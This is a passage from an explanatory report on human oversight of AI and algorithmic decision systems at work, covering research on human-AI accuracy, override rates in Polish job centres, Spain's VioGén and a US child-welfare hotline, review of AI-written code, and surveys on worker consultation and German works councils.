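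That last part is the participants' own judgement, and a year of production figures might not support it. People who have just negotiated a compromise have some reason to think well of it, but they also know the work, and the managers among them had little reason to sacrifice productivity. Milanez calls for research with more participants, and in other sectors and countries, to substantiate the findings. Results may well differ elsewhere, because German works councils have legal rights that make it risky for managers to ignore them. The agreement was also about how to design the system, so it doesn't show whether workers could have persuaded a firm not to use it.

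In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked overseers to redesign their own tools. Twelve people from psychology and computer science, all with grading experience, attended four workshops in groups of three. They first had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants started grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they didn't have enough time for this. They described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about only taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group.

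Each group then designed an interface on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer to avoid slipping back into grading. One of them also separated finding errors from fixing them. A participant suggested displaying the AI's grading policy instead of individual results. These overseers were willing to give up some power over single answers to concentrate on the whole system, which is a step from being in the loop towards being in command.

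Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on what makes work satisfying and drew up twelve design considerations, such as making the overseer's role clear and showing the effect of her interventions. They did not test whether such an interface helps people catch more errors. The participants, all aged 20 to 32, also had no say over whether a university should let AI grade its students.

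### When a final say costs accuracy

Giving a person the final say can make a good system perform worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

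*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example of such a loss, from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, and together they managed 69%. Someone who is right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question is barely better than a coin. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the AI is right in more than two-thirds of their disagreements:

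(0.73 × 0.45) / (0.73 × 0.45 + 0.27 × 0.55) ≈ 0.69

Giving a person the final say reduces accuracy when the AI is better than she is at the cases in question and she can't tell which answers to distrust. She should then defer to the AI unless she has a good reason to think a particular answer is wrong.

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled date from 2020 to 2023, and most used older kinds of AI. The problem may have been going away. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The losses came from decision-making tasks, while people and AI did better together at creating content.

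*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same research group, found that the problem persists. People with AI still beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. That loss is bigger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not really have grown. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so an average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

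The way people work with AI can greatly affect how much they gain from it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it gained very little from its ability.

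In a later trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, the clinician and the AI each made a separate assessment, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, both improvements on the 75% scored by clinicians using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of clinicians working with it, but there is no sign that the clinicians added accuracy.

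Researchers have since tested how well people oversee AI itself. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than using the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between the two judgements could have added at most 8.9 points.

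Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and found considerable room for people and AI to correct each other's mistakes. But people with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose. An employer who looked only at accuracy would think oversight had improved, although the overseers had become worse at the part of the job that only they could do.

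Better AI may make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters given high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given deliberately imperfect AI.

These findings are strong evidence against having a person approve or correct every output to improve accuracy. They are weaker evidence against human-in-command oversight, because the person in command can let the software decide some cases alone and bar it from others. That person may also accept some loss of accuracy for a good reason. The Joint Research Centre's fair AI was less accurate than the discriminatory one, and many firms would rightly choose it anyway. A rejected applicant may also want to hear the reasons from a person who can change the decision.

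### Keeping the software away from the hardest cases

Of the 1,000 rankings in the earlier example, the software got 20 wrong, and a reviewer who checked them all raised that to 59. Suppose the director instead stops the review and has recruiters decide the 100 hardest applications without the software. Those 100 contain 15 of the software's 20 errors, and the recruiters get 8 of the 100 wrong.

| | The other 900 | The hardest 100 | Total errors |
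|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Recruiters decide the hardest 100 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

Errors fall from 20 to 13, and the recruiters spend less time. They need about 17 hours for the 100 applications at ten minutes each, compared with over 33 hours to check all 1,000 at two minutes each.

The recruiters aren't better than the software in general. Their error rate of 8% is four times the software's overall rate of 2%. They help because the software gets 15% of the hardest cases wrong. If *n* is the number of cases that the firm withdraws, *k* the number of errors the software would have made in them, and *h* the share that people get wrong, the total falls only when

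*h* < *k* / *n*

Here *k* / *n* is 15%. The result depends on several assumptions, and it is easy to see what happens when one of them fails:

| What changes | Errors if software decides everything | Errors if recruiters decide 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 13 |
| Recruiters get 15% of the hardest cases wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Recruiters get 20% of them wrong | 20 | 25 |
| The firm can't identify the hard cases and picks 100 at random | 20 | 26 |
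| New software makes only 5 errors in the hardest 100 | 10 | 13 |

The most doubtful assumption is that the firm can find the hard cases in advance. If the recruiters decided 100 applications chosen at random, they would replace only about two software errors with eight of their own. The 8% also has to be the recruiters' error rate on *hard* applications. If the firm measured it on ordinary ones, the rate on hard ones could easily be above 15%, since applications that are hard for the software may also be hard for people.

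The calculation also assumes that nobody overrides the other 900 rankings. If a reviewer kept overriding 5% of the correct ones, she would add about 45 errors and cancel the gain. Both halves of the example also treat every error as equally bad.

An experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests that giving people more say can work. The task was to check whether AI output was factually correct, and people took over the cases in which an AI rater was least confident. The AI rater alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided the low-confidence cases, and to 91.3% when they also had help from an AI that gave them evidence without its reasoning or verdict.

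Showing people evidence without a verdict improved their decisions when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The hiring firm could likewise have its software find the relevant parts of a long application and hide the score. But the researchers call this kind of teamwork a "moving target". As the last row of the table shows, a better version of the software can make a helpful division of labour harmful, so somebody has to recheck the figures after each update and have the authority to change who decides.

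Low confidence won't reveal every kind of mistake either. The software that learned to mark people down for taking a year off to care for a parent may do so with high confidence. All five errors left among the 900 could involve carers, and the director would see only that errors had fallen from 20 to 13.

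## How often people overrule AI systems in everyday use

A personnel director seldom knows how many errors her hiring software makes, because nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job. But she can count how often people override it. The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that people disregard, change or reverse. Public agencies and software companies have published several override rates, most of them low. A low rate does not by itself show that the oversight is a formality.

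### What an override rate can show

Suppose a recruiter overrides 20 of 1,000 rankings, a rate of 2%. At least four situations could produce that figure:

| Situation | Wrong before review | Errors she fixes | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful recruiter | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Poor software, recruiter with no time | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Poor software, recruiter who spots 90 errors but may change only 20 rankings | 100 | 20 | 80 |
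| Good software, recruiter who overrides at random | 20 | About 0 | About 39 |

With *e* again standing for the software's error rate, *c* for the share of errors caught and *f* for the share of correct rankings wrongly overridden,

override rate = *c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

The director knows the left-hand side but none of the three quantities on the right. To learn more, she could ask an experienced colleague to reread 100 of the 980 rankings that the recruiter left alone. He would find no errors in the first situation and about eight in the second or third. Rereading the 20 overrides would show whether the recruiter overrides at random. To tell an overloaded recruiter from a powerless one, the director would also need a record of every ranking the recruiter disagreed with, including those the recruiter did not change.

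People with the formal power to override an AI system may not use it because they feel unqualified to challenge the system or fear blame, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). If someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, which some researchers call "quasi-automation". The EDPS wants organisations to presume that this is happening wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. That is a sensible precaution, but a low override rate can't confirm that decisions are being made this way, because people also rarely override a system that is usually right.

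### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, or "profiles". According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the software scored 24 pieces of information, eight from the person's registration and the rest from an interview. The clerk had to fit each interview answer into a fixed list, which had 22 options for what kept the person out of work.

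The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About two-thirds of people were in the second profile, which got most of the resources. Around 30% were in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them.

Clerks using the Polish labour ministry's system could reject the computer's choice. They did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics, while another count found corrections in fewer than 4% of cases. Poland had over 2 million registered unemployed people when the ministry began work on the system in 2012, so each percentage point could mean about 20,000 people.

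Good software is unlikely to explain such low rates, since in the government's own evaluation 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) examines why staff who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to overrule it, and finds causes in the policy and in how the offices worked, as well as in individual clerks. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Clerks also had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one.

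The low rate also understates human influence, because clerks sometimes chose questionnaire answers that would produce the profile they wanted, and the records showed no override. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment and sometimes adjusted it to suit the unemployed person. These workarounds may have helped people, but they left managers with no evidence that the scoring was bad.

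The ministry had far more influence than any clerk. It set the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. Clerks couldn't have altered these targets, even with unlimited time and a fearless supervisor. The ministry estimated that its change would affect more than 10% of unemployed people, more than clerks moved by overriding the system. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that official talk of a progressive, scientific tool hid a change in unemployed people's social rights.

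People outside the job centres eventually stopped the system. The unemployed had no right to challenge their profiles, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to get the scoring rules and published them. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that parliament should have decided what data the tool could use, instead of leaving it to the government. The government abandoned profiling in 2019.

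### Spain's VioGén scores

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. After a woman makes a complaint, an officer answers a few dozen questions about the case. The software then assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the police give her.

In a 2022 audit, the Eticas Foundation, a group that examines algorithms, reported that Spanish officers kept the risk level the software assigned in about 95% of cases. That implies an override rate of around 5%, several times Poland's early figure, but the two rates measure different things because Spanish officers could raise the level but not lower it. The Spanish rate therefore excludes cases where an officer thought the software had exaggerated the danger.

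The restriction is understandable, because underestimating the danger can lead to a woman's death. But police who are guarding someone at low risk have less time for someone at high risk. Officers had half of the recruiter's power over individual results and none of the director's power.

Spain still uses VioGén. A second version came into use in 2025 and dropped the lowest category, which was for women the software rated as at no appreciable risk. Officers could move individual women to a higher category, but only the people who run the system could abolish the category itself.

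### The hotline with the miscalculated scores

A software fault at a US child-welfare hotline let researchers tell which outputs were wrong, which the Polish and Spanish figures don't allow. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate.

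In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses public records to score each referral from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from the home, or that someone will call about the child again. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the tool labelled an investigation "mandatory", but a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

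Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score, though most were correct or close. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017 and compared them with what staff had decided.

Staff investigated 66% of the referrals that the tool labelled mandatory, overriding the label about a third of the time. They investigated only 57% of the referrals that it labelled mandatory by mistake, so they were more likely to overrule the tool when it was wrong, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval.

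Hotline staff did even better with scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of the underscored referrals for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the hotline staff had apparently noticed real problems.

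The useful evidence here is the difference between the rates for right and wrong scores, which a single override rate can't show. The tool wasn't necessarily wrong in the third of "mandatory" cases that workers declined to investigate. A worker might have declined because the county had just looked into the same family. The 57% also doesn't mean that staff were fooled more than half the time, because the corrected score is itself only a prediction, and a family with a corrected score of 16 may well need a visit.

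De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to information was a key reason for the result. Staff heard the call and could themselves open the county's records, which still held the correct figures where the tool had read zeros. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of factors might have exposed the fault, or it might have led staff to think they didn't need to open the records.

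Polish clerks and Spanish officers also spoke to the people concerned, so they had some outside information. But much of what a clerk learned in the interview went into the questionnaire whose answers determined the score. Hotline staff could compare the score with information from another source.

Call workers also had more discretion. The county did not expect them to follow the score every time, because the risk it measured was only one of the things they had to consider. They could investigate a family with a low score without permission, and needed it only to turn down the highest-risk referrals. This discretion still applied to single cases, and nothing in the study suggests that a call worker could change the threshold of 18 or have the county withdraw the tool.

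The county fixed the fault and kept using the tool, moving to a rebuilt version in 2018. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. A call worker who corrects one score at a time would struggle to answer that question, because it concerns the tool's overall effects.

### From approving steps to stepping in

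Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps. Their users face decisions much more often than a hotline worker does. Anthropic reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could let it proceed without asking.

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy found that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had completed roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

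Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms of the 2019 Guidelines, they have moved from human-in-the-loop towards human-on-the-loop oversight.

The higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users are more watchful, though that interpretation is plausible. Users who approve every step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while those who have turned approval off have to interrupt, so interruptions would rise even if both groups noticed the same number of problems. We also don't know how many interruptions fixed a mistake and how many added a detail the user had forgotten to mention. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

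The old manual approvals may not have provided much oversight either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and warns that manual review can become habitual. As with Poland's 99%, though, the rate alone doesn't show whether people reviewed carefully. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful person would also approve nearly every time.

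Choosing how much the agent may do alone is a small part of command. A developer might let it run tests freely but require her approval before it deletes a file, which is much like choosing a row in Miller's table of authority. She makes that choice for her own work, while her employer decides whether to use agents at all. The company that makes the agent also has a large influence, because many people never change the default settings.

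### What happened when a company doubled its output

Anthropic's figures cover people directing an agent while it works. At most software companies, a colleague is also supposed to review the result before it becomes part of the product. Developers submit each set of changes as a "pull request", which the reviewer can comment on, approve or send back.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools. By the end of the study, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

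| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share reviewed by software | About 19% | About 84% |

Output therefore doubled, though AI may not account for all of the increase. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and found that AI use explained an increase of roughly 1.5 times. The remaining growth reached everyone at once in early 2026 and could have come from AI or something else.

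The number of pull requests across the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

Of every 100 pull requests before the change, people reviewed 89 and did not review 11. For every 100 earlier pull requests there were later 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and did not review about 99. If the figures cover roughly the same period, people were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before, while the number that no colleague had reviewed grew about ninefold. More went unreviewed because there was too much to read, not because reviewers had become lazy.

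The available measures did not show a collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and such pull requests did not make up more of developers' work after they adopted AI. After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review. These changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, so people did not approve all of them without scrutiny.

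This could mean that much of the earlier human review had added little, or that the automated reviewers were good enough to replace it. But reverted changes are a crude measure, because they leave out faults that nobody has found yet and code that works today but will be very hard to modify in three years. He and his colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they could not rule out that quality had suffered.

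The result matters for human-in-command oversight because the technology chief, not the reviewers, set the target. It counted merged changes and ignored how carefully anyone had read them, and a reviewer with 60 requests in the queue could not lower it. The company also began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. He et al. recommend that companies take three steps, all of which are jobs for someone in command: set goals for the depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

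Open-source projects show a less dramatic pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. The rate for changes with visible AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use, so part of the difference probably comes from those contributors or their projects.

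### Why the rates differ

The people in these examples had very different jobs. The entries on time are rough judgements, because none of the figures above measures minutes per decision.

| Person | Volume | Time per decision | Outside information | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish clerk | Heavy caseload | Too little to consider most profiles in detail | The interview, largely reduced to fixed answers | Yes, with a justification and some risk of trouble |
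| Spanish officer | An assessment for each complaint, with later updates | Limited by the urgency of protection | The woman's account and police records | Only to raise the risk level |
| Hotline worker | One referral at a time | Apparently enough to look things up | The call and the county's own records | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest risks |
| User of a coding agent | Many steps in each session | As long as she likes, though the agent may have to wait | The code, its tests and her own aims | Can refuse, interrupt or redirect |
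| Code reviewer | Twice as many changes as before | Probably less than before | The code and the colleague who submitted it | Can withhold approval, unless the change skips human review |

The best evidence of people catching a system's mistakes comes from the hotline, where staff had both independent information and authority they could use. Polish clerks had formal authority but rarely used it. Real authority may make people better overseers, but these observations of people at work can't establish that, because nobody assigned the roles at random.

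The hotline staff also had years of practice without a tool, and a phone call about a frightened child probably holds a person's attention better than one more questionnaire in a long series. The county was unusually open about its software fault, so it may be better run in other ways too. Any of these differences could explain part of the result, so the effect of a wider role can't be separated from the effects of the staff and their tasks.

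The coding figures have the same weakness, because developers chose how much to use AI and how closely to watch it. Those who gave an agent more freedom may have been working on safer tasks. Laboratory studies can assign roles at random, but their participants don't have a caseload or worry about a supervisor.

An agency could combine the two approaches. Poland had job centres in almost 350 towns and cities, and the ministry could have picked half of them by lottery, stopped requiring clerks there to justify changing a profile, and given them ten more minutes per person. It could then have compared how often clerks in each half changed a profile, and how many of the people whose profiles they changed had found work a year later.

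## Surveys and company studies on who decides how AI is used at work

The clerks in Poland's job centres could not change the formula that sorted the unemployed, and the reviewers at the software company could not change the target that doubled their workload. Most Europeans support giving workers a say in such systems. In spring 2024, 77% favoured rules on involving workers in the design and adoption of workplace technology, according to Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025). Researchers have also studied how often employers consult their staff, and whether AI has better results where they do.

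### Consultation in factories and banks

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran two surveys on AI at work in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence, job quality and inclusiveness* describes the method. Pollsters telephoned managers at 2,053 firms with at least 20 employees, and 5,334 workers from paid survey panels answered online. The managers and workers were all in manufacturing or finance, in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom or the United States.

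The survey answers, published in 2023, were mostly positive. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, four in five workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and three in five said they enjoyed work more. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* reports that training and consultation were both associated with better outcomes for workers. For example, *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* (Cazes, 2023) reports that people in firms that consulted workers or their representatives were 9 percentage points more likely to say AI had improved health and safety. Consultation was typically about twice as common in Germany or the UK as in the US.

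The pollsters asked employers whether they consult workers or their representatives about "the use of new technologies in the workplace". This covers any new technology, so a manager could truthfully say yes because of a meeting about new tablets. The question also doesn't cover when the consultation happened or whether it changed anything.

It is also unclear whose opinion the 9 points represent. Cazes attributes the answers to workers, but according to the note under her chart, employers gave them. If the note is right, the same manager may have judged both how well the firm consults and how well its AI turned out, and a manager who is proud of one will probably rate the other generously.

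### Why consultation may not be the cause

Cazes says the survey cannot show that consultation makes AI safer or more productive. The simplest alternative explanation is that well-run firms both consult their staff and introduce software carefully.

Suppose that AI improves safety in 60% of well-run firms and 40% of other firms, and that consultation makes no difference at all. Well-run firms are more likely to consult, so they make up 75 of every 100 firms that do and only 30 of every 100 that don't. These numbers are invented:

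| | Well-run firms | Other firms | Firms where AI improved safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 firms that consult | 75 | 25 | 45 + 10 = 55 |
| 100 firms that don't | 30 | 70 | 18 + 28 = 46 |

The gap is 9 points, the same as in the survey, although consultation did nothing.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a manager whose last AI project went smoothly has less to fear from asking staff about the next one. Cazes adds that being asked for an opinion may itself make people think better of the AI, even if little has changed. That might improve morale without making the work any safer. The surveys also reached only people who still had a job after their firm adopted AI, so staff at some firms could be content because those who objected had been driven out.

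Cazes looked for firmer evidence in a 2019 survey of 45,420 workplaces in 33 countries, which asked about physical conditions such as noise and heavy loads. AI use was associated with a reduction in heavy lifting that was 3 percentage points larger in workplaces with a works council (an elected body that represents employees) and 4 points larger in those with a health and safety representative or committee. This evidence is better in one respect, because heavy lifting is less subjective than dissatisfaction.

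But the data did not record AI directly. A workplace counted as using AI if it had robots that interact with workers, wearable devices, or machines or software that set the pace of work or monitored performance, many of which contain no AI. Cazes controlled for country, industry, size and several other differences between workplaces, but she had no data on how technologically advanced each one was. Also, where software monitored performance, worker representation was unexpectedly associated with more repetitive arm movements. Cazes suspects reverse causality, which seems plausible, since workers with arm pain have good reason to elect a representative.

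The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026 with more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers, in more countries and industries. The first brief on the results, *The employment impact of AI*, covers jobs and hiring. The main figures on consultation are still from 2022, when few office workers had used a chatbot for their job.

### How many workers have software for a boss

In the 2022 surveys, workers subject to algorithmic management were among the least positive about AI. Estimates of how many such workers there are depend heavily on who is asked.

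The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports on a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick poll for the European Commission, of small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "mid-caps". *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, uses employees' answers from 2024.

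| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Mid-level managers | The firm provides at least one of 15 tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers | 90% in the US, 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, 40% in Japan |
| Flash Eurobarometer, October 2026 | Smaller and mid-sized EU firms | The firm uses AI or algorithmic management | 42% |
| Eurofound, October 2026 | EU employees | A computer program monitors my performance, allocates my tasks or sets my hours | 19%, 18% and 10% |

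These figures don't contradict each other. The OECD's list includes software that allocates work schedules, with or without AI, so a restaurant chain that plans shifts with an ordinary app would count, even if the app covered only the waiters. Employees can report only what they notice, so someone who doesn't know that a program times her calls will tell Eurofound that none does.

The Flash Eurobarometer has the opposite problem, because its 42% includes firms that use AI for things other than managing people. Of the firms that used AI, 47% named customer service, the most common use, and 36% named performance and productivity monitoring. That 36% is about 15% of all the firms surveyed (0.42 × 0.36 ≈ 0.15). Most of the firms that used AI called their use limited and experimental.

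According to Aloisi and De Stefano, only 2% of firms said they fully automate decisions, and nearly half of the employers distrust AI for staffing decisions. These figures are only partly reassuring, because a firm where a manager signs whatever the software recommends would presumably also say that people decide. The 2% figure measures how many firms have removed people from decisions, but it is little evidence of how much people do at the other firms.

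### What the managers worry about

Among managers whose firms use the tools, 28% told the OECD that it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision, 27% that they could not follow the software's logic, and 27% that it did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. Yet 60% thought the tools had improved their own decisions, partly because they had more information and could decide faster.

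A manager can hold both views. She may be glad of a dashboard that shows who is behind schedule but not understand why it rates one of her best people as a problem. By the standards of Sterz and colleagues, the managers who can't follow the logic have weak epistemic access, whatever authority their job title gives them. Those who don't know who is accountable could easily turn out to be accountable themselves when something goes wrong.

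Some of the other 72% of managers may also work in firms where accountability is unclear. The pollsters asked which problems managers had observed at work, and a manager who has never seen the software make a serious mistake may never have wondered who would answer for it.

Almost nine in ten managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, and almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives. The OECD acknowledges that nobody knows yet how well these measures work.

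Workers sometimes seem to have influence without being formally consulted. Among firms that had not adopted the tools, cost was the main reason, but staff resistance was the second most common reason in every country except the US. In some firms, then, the likelihood of resistance seems to have helped settle the biggest question in human-in-command oversight, whether to use the system at all. However, these reasons were given by managers, who may find it easier to blame staff than to admit that the firm never got round to adopting the tools.

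### Monitoring and job strain

Eurofound's report is about how algorithmic management software affects people's jobs. It uses the concept of job strain, which occurs when a job's demands exceed the resources, such as autonomy and support, that a person has to meet them. Employees subject to this software generally reported more strain. The link was strongest for software that monitors performance or sets working hours, and weakest for software that assigns tasks.

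Monitoring looked worst overall. Employees in strained jobs whose performance was monitored by software reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would add up to, though the extra effect was small. Automated scheduling, by contrast, may have slightly reduced the effects of job strain. The OECD's 2022 survey is consistent with the finding on monitoring. Among workers who said their employer's AI collected data on them, 62% in finance and 56% in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform.

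If monitoring causes the harm, a director could avoid much of it by using software to distribute work but not to monitor workers. A technical monitor could not make that choice, and she would see no reason to ask for it in her accuracy figures, because a program can measure exhausted people accurately. But employers may also choose to monitor jobs that were already stressful, such as call-centre work, which was hard on people long before software scored the calls.

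Eurofound compared employees who have such software with employees who don't, so its comparison can't show whether people cope better with monitoring if they helped decide what the employer would monitor. Evidence from a country where workers have a legal right to take part in that decision can help show this.

### Works councils in Germany

German works councils have more power than workers get from most of the consultation in these surveys. The Works Constitution Act gives the councils a say over guidelines for selecting recruits. It also requires their consent before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Most workplace software logs what people do, so the consent requirement covers a great deal of AI. When a council has to assess an AI system, the law also treats bringing in an expert as necessary, so the council doesn't have to argue that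 it needs one.

This right doesn't cover every use of AI. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The works council had wanted a say, but the employer couldn't see what staff did in those accounts and so couldn't use them for monitoring. An employer needs the council's consent only if a system can monitor employees, whether or not it might make their work duller or weaken their skills.

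Works councils also need to know that a system exists. Cazes cites a 2019 survey by the German union ver.di in which almost two-thirds of works councils and similar bodies had no part in planning or introducing AI projects, and a third did not know whether their employer used AI. Some employers may be concealing their use of AI, but it can also arrive in an update to software that the council approved years ago, and nobody thinks of it as new. The employer may not know much either, if the software company won't explain how its product works.

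*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares how works councils in three German information and communications technology companies tried to influence the adoption and use of AI tools, and investigates the conditions under which workers gain a say. All three councils work under the same national law, so the law alone can't explain any differences in what they achieve, but expertise, union support or management's attitude might. The choice of industry limits how widely the findings apply, because a council at a technology company can probably find a colleague who understands the software, while a council at a furniture maker may have to hire someone who does.

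A larger study by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin covers 440 German manufacturing and service companies with more than 50 employees. By 2025, 62% of them used AI in regular operations, up from 50% a year earlier, and a quarter were using or piloting it in human resources. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports that management actively involved the works council from the start in about 53% of cases, and that employees in those cases complained significantly less about stressful work intensification. In the other cases, mistrust of AI grew quickly.

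The researchers interviewed managers and, in more than 230 companies, also the chair of the works council, although heise online attributes the complaints to employees. A chair may know the workforce well, but her own targets did not go up. If management involved her early, she also helped shape the result and may be inclined to defend it.

In the interviews, managers tended to view the effects of AI on people's work favourably, while works council chairs feared that employees would gradually lose control over how they do their jobs. A survey of managers alone, like the OECD's on algorithmic management, would have missed the chairs' concerns.

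Whoever answers its questions, the study also cannot separate the effect of early involvement from what employers already intended. A manager who plans to use AI to make people work faster has a strong reason to keep the works council out of the planning. Work would then intensify most in the firms without early involvement, even if involvement did nothing to prevent it. Martin Krzywdzinski, one of the researchers, reads the results more hopefully. He accepts that consultation can slow the introduction of a system but thinks the delay is worth it. He may well be right, but confirming it would require knowing what the employers had planned before they talked to anyone.

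### Having a say and using it

People can report formal influence fairly reliably. A manager knows whether the firm has a works council, and the council's chair knows whether anyone told her about new software. Others can check both answers against documents.

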